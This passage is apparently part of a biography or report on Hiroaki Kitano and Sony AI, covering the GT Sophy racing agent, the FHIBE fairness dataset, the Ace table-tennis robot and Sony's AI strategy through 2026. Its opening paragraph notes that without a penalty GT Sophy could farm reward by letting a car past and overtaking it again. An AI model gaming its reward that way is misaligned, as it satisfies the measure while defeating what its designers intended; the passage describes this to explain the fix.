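Here d is the distance to the opponent before the action and d′ is the distance afterwards, with distances counted as negative when the opponent is behind. GT Sophy earns 1 for closing a gap from 12 metres to 11 and loses 1 if the gap grows from 12 metres to 13. Without this penalty, the agent could keep collecting reward by repeatedly letting a car past and overtaking it again.

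Racing etiquette was much harder to quantify. Human stewards consider context and fault when they judge collisions. The team tried to model blame, but as the model became more accurate, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised GT Sophy for any collision, whoever caused it, with extra penalties for running into the car in front and, on the fastest track, for unsporting contact. Raising only the general penalty on that track had made the agent timid.

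Training GT Sophy only against copies of itself, the usual method for games such as Go, also fell short. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has only followed its own copies will run into the back of that car. So the team added older versions of GT Sophy and the game's slower built-in drivers as opponents.

Some skills were rarely needed in ordinary races. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely in another car's slipstream, where air resistance is lower, and then pulls out to overtake. The chance may come once in a race or not at all. A retired competitive player picked out situations like this on each track, and the team made the agent practise many variations of them. Some of the practice opponents always kept to the left, so that the agent would also learn to pass on the right.

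### The 2021 matches

On 2 July 2021 three leading players each tried to beat GT Sophy's lap time on an empty track, and all three failed.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | GT Sophy's lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

Gallo had watched the agent's line through the corners, and he later got down to 114.181 seconds, faster than its lap on the day.

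The same event included team races between four of the best Japanese players and four copies of GT Sophy. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, and the third race counted double. The humans won 86–70. The team then enlarged the network, changed the training and improved the mix of practice opponents, and on 21 October GT Sophy won the rematch 104–52. In the last race one of its cars hit a human driver's car at the first chicane, slid off and dropped to last place, then came back to win.

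GT Sophy had some advantages that no human has. It could see behind as clearly as ahead, and it reacted in about 25 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for a professional athlete. When Wurman and colleagues retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, it still set a superhuman lap time, so quick reactions don't explain its speed. But they ran that test only on an empty track, and quick reactions probably help more among other cars.

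GT Sophy was not a perfectly fair driver either. In the October race at Sarthe, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one. Its strategy was also weak. It passed at the first opportunity, sometimes so early on a straight that the opponent could use the slipstream to pass it back. This may be partly because its training heavily discounted later rewards.

Wurman managed the project. The paper credits Kitano and Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, with conceiving it and setting it up. Others also contributed to the idea. Sony AI (2023), announcing a documentary about the team, mentions a developer who tinkered with early versions at home in a Tokyo apartment.

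Players first met GT Sophy in February 2023, when Sony AI released it in Gran Turismo 7 for a few weeks (Sony AI, 2023). It drove four cars on four tracks. A permanent version followed in November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks (Sony AI, 2023). By then the goal had changed. Most players don't enjoy losing to a champion every time, so the developers had to make GT Sophy a good opponent for beginners too. The game's maker belongs to the same group as Sony AI, so Gran Turismo was about as easy a route into a product as Sony AI could have had. Even so, it was quick to go from a research paper to a permanent feature in under two years.

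### Gastronomy and image sensors

The gastronomy project was more ambitious. Sony AI (2020) planned a recipe app, a cooking robot and a worldwide community of chefs. The app would use data on taste, aroma, nutrition and molecular structure to suggest combinations of ingredients. In one example, a chef enters chocolate and sake, and the app suggests cauliflower, nori and sea urchin. The robot would help with every step from preparing ingredients to plating, and might cook a chef's dishes for people far away. Kitano linked the project to health, sustainability and Synecoculture, the many-species farming method Funabashi was developing at Sony CSL.

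Sony AI interviewed 18 chefs and food experts and took on Hajime Yoneda, who runs a restaurant with three Michelin stars, as an adviser. The research included RecipeBowl, a 2021 system that suggests what would go with a given set of ingredients, and a 2022 paper on making such suggestions easier to interpret. Sony AI's page *Michael Spranger* includes both in its list of publications. Neither the app nor the robot seems to have become a product.

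Gastronomy was still a flagship in November 2023, but it was no longer among the six that Sony AI (2024) listed in July 2024. Gaming, ethics, and imaging and sensing remained, while robotics, scientific discovery and tools for creators were new. Sony AI may still have people working on food. The gastronomy project had the weakest position from the start, because no Sony business was waiting for its results.

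Imaging and sensing had such a business and has survived, though its results are less visible to outsiders. Sony Research's *Pioneering the Future of Creation* describes work with Sony Semiconductor Solutions, the group's sensor maker, on chip design and manufacture, the steps between the sensor and the finished image, and machine learning that protects privacy. The published papers include Argus, a compact vision model from 2025 that handles several tasks, and a 2023 method that lets a model adapt to changing conditions with less memory. Small models suit cameras and sensors, which have little memory or power to spare. These publications don't show how much the work has improved the chips Sony sells.

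### FHIBE

AI ethics had become a fourth flagship by early 2023. Alice Xiang, who studies bias, leads it. She also oversees AI ethics governance across Sony's businesses (Sony AI, 2025).

Her group's best-known result is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs for testing whether computer vision works equally well for different people. Sony AI calls it a "consent-driven benchmark years in the making". It appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, with Xiang as first author.

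FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, with detailed labels for the body, the face, the lighting and the camera. The team paid participants, obtained their consent, let them withdraw it later and had them describe themselves. Developers have usually built image datasets by collecting pictures from the web without asking the people in them. Those datasets also tend to contain many more people from some countries than from others, and someone else has to guess each person's age or ancestry.

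A tester runs an existing model, such as a face detector, on the images and compares its error rates between groups. The labels can then help explain a gap. Some models did worse on people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and the researchers traced part of this to the greater variety of these people's hairstyles. Knowing this, a developer can, for instance, train the model on more kinds of hair. A difference in accuracy alone gives little idea of what to fix.

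The dataset is small because asking people for pictures and paying them costs much more than copying pictures. It has about 24 people per country on average, which is enough to compare large groups but far too few to measure how a model treats smaller ones, such as older women in one country. Finding bias with the dataset also doesn't ensure that a company will fix it.

### Project Ace

Sony AI's robotics group applied the approach behind GT Sophy to a physical robot, Ace, which plays table tennis. Peter Dürr, the director of the Zürich office and a co-author of the GT Sophy paper, led the project. Like RoboCup, the project uses a sport that requires perception, decision-making and movement to work together at speed.

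Spin is the main difficulty because it bends the ball's flight and changes the bounce, and the robot has a fraction of a second to measure it. Sony AI (2026) describes nine cameras that locate the ball in three dimensions and three more units that follow it with moving mirrors and measure its rotation. Those three use event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness at each pixel and so respond much faster than an ordinary video camera. Both kinds of sensor come from Sony Semiconductor Solutions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then controls a fast, light robot arm.

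The *Nature* paper of April 2026 covers matches played a year earlier. Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, defined as people who have played for more than ten years and train about 20 hours a week. It returned over 75% of balls spinning at up to 450 radians per second (about 72 turns a second) and scored 16 points directly from its serve, compared with eight for the elite players.

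Sony's table tennis robot lost to both professionals it faced but won one game, Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports. heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* reports that it won one of seven matches against professionals, probably confusing games with matches.

Ace beat one of two professionals in December 2025 and won matches against seven of eight between February and April 2026, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). They included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world in women's singles, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five.

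The improvement came mostly from retraining. The team used shots from the earlier matches, enlarged the networks, and replaced separate policies with a single one that could aim left, middle or right with three kinds of spin. A new reward encouraged the robot to move early to where it would need to hit the ball. The engineers also made the robot more than 4 kilograms lighter and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

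Sony AI's conclusion that Ace can consistently outperform professionals is right for the women it played but too strong for the men. Ace won most of its matches against every woman, but among the four men it lost to one, won one match in three against another and won half against a third. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires, and all the players were facing the robot for the first time, in short matches. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, which seems a fair summary of the scores.

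Stone has compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, but Deep Blue beat the world champion, and Ace has not yet beaten the best male players. It is still a remarkable robot, and if it keeps improving as fast as it did that year, it may soon beat them.

### From Kitano to Spranger

Kitano was still chief executive of Sony AI in March 2022, when Sony AI (2022) announced his new term on a Singapore government council on AI ethics. He became Sony Group's chief technology officer the next month. In April 2023, Sony AI became part of Sony Research, a new subsidiary under Kitano (Sony, 2023).

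Spranger was still chief operating officer of Sony AI in February 2023, and Sony AI (2023) called him its president on 15 September. He therefore took over from Kitano between those dates, most likely in the April reorganisation. Kitano remained above him for a time as head of Sony Research. The appointment offered continuity, since Spranger had been Kitano's deputy since at least 2020. He is a roboticist by training and also holds a research post at Sony CSL.

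Sony AI still organises its work into flagships, and two of the first three remain. Sony AI's *Leadership* now lists Stone as chief scientist, Wurman as deputy president and Dürr as a member of the leadership team. The unit also still favours public contests against human experts, a preference it took from Kitano.

Among the newer flagships, ethics grew out of an exploratory theme in the 2019 announcement. Scientific discovery is close to Kitano's own interest in automating research, but Spranger had been working on it too. In 2020 he co-wrote papers on software that searches the biomedical literature for promising links between diseases, drugs and genes.

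## Chief technology officer and Sony's AI strategy since 2022

Eight months after becoming chief technology officer, Kitano set out a research strategy for the whole Sony Group. According to drone.jp (2022), he presented it on 6 December 2022 to coincide with a technology fair that Sony has held internally since 1973. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier, so Kitano drew up the plan before most companies had thought seriously about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

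### Three fields in a loop

Kitano gave Sony's researchers the mission to "push our civilization forward and make this planet sustainable", according to NikKTech (2022). Sony CSL had added "and Our Planet" to its mission ten months earlier, so he was using the laboratory's language at a company that mostly sells entertainment and electronics.

Kitano chose sensing, AI and virtual spaces as the three fields for the group's research. Sensing means measuring the physical world, for instance with cameras. Virtual spaces are computer-generated places that people can watch or enter. AI would learn from both and then help improve them. Kitano hoped this loop would turn Sony into an "AI and data-driven company", and he wanted Sony to start developing large AI models to speed it up.

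Sport shows how the fields were meant to work together. Sony owned Hawk-Eye, whose cameras track the ball and the players, and Beyond Sports, which turns such data into computer graphics. At the CES electronics show in January 2023, Sony (2023) demonstrated turning data captured on the field into virtual scenes in real time. If a striker scores from a corner, for example, the cameras record where everyone was, and software rebuilds the goal as an animation that a fan can watch from the goalkeeper's position. In Kitano's scheme, an AI model could then learn from thousands of such goals how defenders usually move. The model might help the cameras follow a player hidden behind others and control realistic defenders in a virtual match.

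Sony had a company at each stage of that chain, which made sport an unusually good case. The three fields were much less useful as a guide to choosing projects, because it is hard to think of a Sony research project that would have fallen outside the plan. The 17 exhibits at the fair included a surgical simulator, a platform for monitoring the environment and a device for releasing smells.

### Sony Research

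The reorganisation that came with the plan had more practical effect. Kitano sorted research by how close it was to a product. Work that served a single business moved to that business, while a new Technology Infrastructure Center developed the basic technology that all Sony's businesses needed. Another division would seek uses inside or outside Sony for results that didn't suit any existing business.

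That last division seems inconsistent with Kitano's practice at Sony CSL, where he wants researchers to apply their own results. He may have thought that this approach works only in a laboratory of forty people.

Sony assigned its riskiest research and the lead on large AI models to Sony Research, the subsidiary that took in Sony AI in April 2023. The subsidiary's purpose was to help creators, a term Sony defined to include people whose work benefits society in other ways.

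It is unclear what has become of Sony Research. The first member list of a government council, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿* from 2023, names Kitano as the company's chief executive. By the council's tenth meeting, the Cabinet Office gave his title at the company as president. Sony CSL's current biography of him doesn't mention Sony Research. Sony now presents its best-known AI research, including the table tennis robot Ace, under the Sony AI name. The subsidiary may still exist legally, but it has not become the public centre of Sony's research that Kitano's plan suggested.

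### The change of April 2025

On 28 January 2025 Sony announced that Hiroki Totoki, its president and finance chief, would become chief executive on 1 April. In the same announcement, Sony (2025) named Kitano Chief Technology Fellow and did not name a new chief technology officer.

Sony divided its senior managers into heads of businesses, "Chief Officers" who help the chief executive run the group, and executives in charge of particular headquarters functions. Kitano was the only person in his category. The announcement lists no area of responsibility for him, although it lists one for nearly everyone else at headquarters.

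Tsuyoshi Kodera, the Chief Digital Officer, oversaw research and development, technology strategy, information systems, security and quality management. He had run the PlayStation business from 2017 to 2019. One level below him, Yoshinori Matsumoto, a senior vice president, was responsible for technology strategy and quality management.

Sony said it was changing the structure to clarify who was responsible for what, but gave no reason for Kitano's own move. Kodera later explained in Sony's *Corporate Report 2025* (2025) why he had merged and reorganised the technology units at headquarters that April. Companies were putting new technology to use faster than ever, he wrote, so Sony's technologists had to work more closely with its businesses, creators and fans.

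Kodera's main project is the Engagement Platform, a shared system for learning what customers like and offering them more of it. It extends PlayStation's accounts, payments and data tools to Sony's other entertainment businesses, as Channel Post MEA's *AWS Powers Sony's Enterprise AI and Engagement Platforms* describes. In an early example, Sony compared data on game playing and headphone use across the United States and Europe, then sent a concert tour of PlayStation game music to cities where many people liked both games and live music.

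### How many employees use AI

Kodera also reported on Enterprise LLM, an in-house service that gives staff access to more than 130 AI models. Sony began expanding it across the group in August 2023, while Kitano was still chief technology officer. By 2025 it had more than 50,000 active users in about 210 group organisations. Staff had run over 300 pilot projects, and more than 50 of these had become part of daily work.

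Sony had about 110,000 employees at the start of that year, so a little under half of them used the service. Totoki gave a higher figure at an industry event, saying that over 50% of employees use AI every day, according to GamesBeat's *Sony's CEO on building a virtuous entertainment cycle*. Both figures could be right if many employees use other AI tools.

To encourage people to try the technology, Sony holds more than 60 training events a year and 300 technical consultations, according to ITU-AJ (2025), a Japanese telecommunications association. But the number of users doesn't show how much time they save. The pilot projects are better evidence, because Sony decided to keep about one in six of them.

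### Totoki's plan of May 2026

Totoki made AI a main theme of his strategy presentation on 8 May 2026. He said that human creativity "must remain at the center" and that AI was a tool for artists, not a replacement for them. Sony's *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records both his speech and a longer account of AI at PlayStation by Hideaki Nishino, the head of that business.

Nishino's clearest example was Mockingbird, a tool that turns camera recordings of an actor's face into a moving 3D model. It does this in a fraction of a second, while animators used to need hours. Palumbo (2026) reports in *Sony Becomes Biggest Publisher to Openly Embrace AI in Game Development* that teams including Naughty Dog and San Diego Studio have adopted it. Nishino named *Horizon Zero Dawn Remastered* as one game that used it. A second tool takes video of a real hairstyle and builds a 3D model with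 hundreds of strands. Studios also use AI to write software, test games and make 3D models.

Players see some of the results directly. The PlayStation 5 Pro uses machine learning to sharpen images, and Gran Turismo includes an AI driver, Sophy. Nishino also described prototypes in which background characters have their own personalities and make the game world respond to the player.

The largest sum he mentioned came from payment processing rather than game development. AI tools that choose the best network for each payment had brought in over $700 million of extra revenue in three years, presumably because fewer purchases failed. That averages about $230 million a year, less than 1% of the business's annual sales of roughly $30 billion.

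Sony Pictures had by then spent more than $50 million on AI, for uses ranging from production planning to converting films to 3D. Totoki also described a trial with the Japanese entertainment company Bandai Namco in making video with generative AI. He reported "massive gains in speed and productivity per person" but gave no figure. The partners also found the models inconsistent and hard to control. A character might look slightly different from one shot to the next, for instance, which an animation director can't accept. To address this, Sony combined several models and fine-tuned some of them, which means it trained them further on a smaller set of examples from its own data.

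Totoki's business argument is that big games have become too expensive to take risks with. He said a major title could cost around ¥50 billion and take five or six years, so publishers rely on a few large franchises. He thinks that if AI lowers the cost, studios can try stranger ideas, one of which might renew the industry as *Fortnite* did.

Investors, however, had noticed that if AI makes games and films cheaper for everybody to make, far more of them will compete for the same hours of attention. Nishino answered that players will turn to familiar series when they have too much choice, and that PlayStation can earn money by recommending games to its 125 million monthly users. He is probably right about the store, which gains from more games no matter who makes them. Sony's own studios are in a weaker position, because a small team with good tools could become a serious competitor.

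### Criticism from creators

In March 2025, a year before that presentation, a leaked Sony video showed an AI version of Aloy, the heroine of the *Horizon* games, answering questions in a synthetic voice. Ashly Burch, the actor who plays Aloy, said the demonstration made her worry about game performance as an art form. She asked for consent, fair pay and openness about how companies use AI versions of actors. American game performers were on strike at the time, and these were some of their demands. Burch said the studio behind *Horizon* had told her that the demonstration used none of her performance and did not reflect anything in active development.

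Nishino answered in 2026 that Sony is "not replacing human performers" and only processes their recordings faster. That is a good defence of Mockingbird, which needs an actor to perform the scene first, but a weaker defence of the prototypes with AI personalities. A character who can reply to anything a player says will speak many lines that no actor has recorded. Sony would have to decide whose voice to use and how to pay that person, which Nishino didn't address in May.

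Public reaction to the May plans seems to have been mild. Hales (2026), in *AI is expected to unleash creativity*, asked where the outrage was and suggested that Microsoft's Xbox would have been received much more harshly for the same claims. Palumbo contrasted Sony with Larian Studios, which gave up AI-made concept art after a public backlash.

Sony's managers sounded more cautious in the summer. At a question session reported in July, they said AI was useful mainly for shortening production and only secondarily for lowering costs, according to Petryszyn (2026), in *Sony mówi wprost*. Nishino said Sony was trying small projects designed around AI from the start while staying realistic about short-term efficiency gains, according to skylark (2026), in *索尼：AI将是PS未来更重要部分 是公司优先事项之一*.

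Sony also has a commercial reason to defend creators, because it owns a great deal of their work. It is developing software to detect unauthorised use of music, and Sony Music wants AI companies to pay for licences and the whole industry to label AI-made songs. These measures protect both artists and the company, but they do less for an animator or a tester whose job AI could do, since that person usually owns no rights in the finished work.

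Some uses of AI are unlikely to raise objections. Many old films survive with dialogue and effects mixed on one soundtrack, and Sony's AI can separate them so that engineers can remix the film in surround sound. Sony (2026) gives *Lawrence of Arabia* and *Gandhi* as examples. Sony began using deep learning for this in 2013, long before Kitano's strategy or Totoki's.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

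| | Kitano's plan, December 2022 | Sony under Totoki, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance civilisation and make the planet sustainable | Help creators and earn more from games, films, music and anime |
| Fields | Sensing, AI and virtual spaces, linked in a loop | Entertainment, with AI as a tool in every business and image sensors as a separate strength |
| AI models | Develop large models at Sony | Use many models and fine-tune some with Sony's data |
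| Data | Learn from real and virtual spaces | Learn what customers like and recommend things to them |
| Research | A new company for disruptive research, with business-specific work moved to the businesses | Headquarters units merged under Kodera, and a smaller budget |

The biggest change is in Sony's approach to AI models. In 2022, a company of Sony's size could reasonably plan to build its own large models. The cost of competing with the leading AI companies then rose enormously, and by 2026 Totoki was talking about working with several kinds of AI without tying Sony to one supplier. That looks like the better choice for Sony, because its advantage is its films, games and recordings, which it can use to adapt a model that someone else has paid to train.

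Sensing remains important to Sony, which still links it to AI as Kitano did. On the day of his May presentation, Totoki announced a preliminary agreement with the chip maker TSMC to form an image-sensor joint venture that Sony would control. He expects demand from "physical AI", AI that operates machines such as cars and robots, though his main aim was to spend less on factories.

Virtual spaces have become less prominent as a separate field. Sony still makes virtual worlds in its games, but it decided to close Pixomondo, a visual effects company that also built computer-generated sets for filming. Sustainability has also become less prominent in the technology strategy. In its 2025 report, Sony kept climate change among its most important topics but removed "technology for sustainability" because it considers technology a means of dealing with many such problems. Totoki did not mention sustainability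 in his May speech.

Sony has also demanded more justification for research. An analyst pointed out in May that spending on research and development would fall from ¥760 billion to ¥700 billion, a cut of about 8%. Totoki said Sony had reviewed its projects over two years and dropped research where it could not stay competitive or "did not see an exit". Kitano had also moved some research closer to the businesses, but he created a division for results with no obvious buyer. Projects of that kind would be less likely to continue under Totoki's criteria.

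### Advising governments

Kitano has advised several governments and international bodies on AI, mostly while he was chief technology officer:

- **Singapore.** He began another term on the government's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data in 2022.
- **Japan's AI Strategy Council.** He joined in May 2023 as one of eight outside experts, under the computer scientist Yutaka Matsuo.
- **United Nations.** He joined the High-level Advisory Body on AI when the secretary-general launched it on 26 October 2023, and was co-chair of one of its working groups.
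- **International AI Safety Report.** The UK government announced him in early 2024 as one of 32 members of the report's advisory panel.
- **OECD Expert Group on AI Futures.** He was a member by March 2025 at the latest, because the OECD's profile of him gives the title he held at Sony from April 2024 until then.
- **Japan's AI Safety Institute.** Sony CSL calls him a member, while the World Economic Forum's profile calls him an advisor. The institute dates from February 2024.

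Kitano continued to work for the Japanese government after he stepped down as chief technology officer. All eight experts from the AI Strategy Council also belong to a larger government panel of 16. The Cabinet Office's member list for that panel gives his title as Chief Technology Fellow, so he joined the panel in April 2025 or later.

None of these posts is good evidence of his personal views. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, governments and international organisations nominate the safety report's panel, which advises the chair on the contents. A member can disagree with a passage and still be named in the report. The UN body recommended an international scientific panel on AI in its final report of September 2024, but 38 people had to agree on that text.

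### Kitano's own views on AI risk

Kitano's own statements are more general. When he joined the UN body, he said that AI would speed up progress and have "an unprecedented impact on us", and he compared the present to a new industrial revolution. He called the proper development and governance of such technologies crucial, in remarks published by OIST, the Okinawa research university where he is an adjunct professor. When he was reappointed in Singapore, he spoke of giving "practical guidance" on trustworthy AI, according to Sony AI.

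From these remarks, he seems to favour governing AI while continuing to build it quickly. He did not say whether governments should license powerful models, which dangers worried him most, or who should be liable when a system does harm, so supporters of either strict or voluntary rules could agree with him.

Kitano included AI scientists, the goal of his Nobel Turing Challenge, among the technologies that need governance. They are hard to govern because he wants them to test hypotheses without first judging their value. In biology, some hypotheses are dangerous to test, such as whether a certain mutation would help a virus spread. Somebody would have to screen for those before the robots started work, and a system that tests thousands of ideas a day would need fast and very reliable screening.
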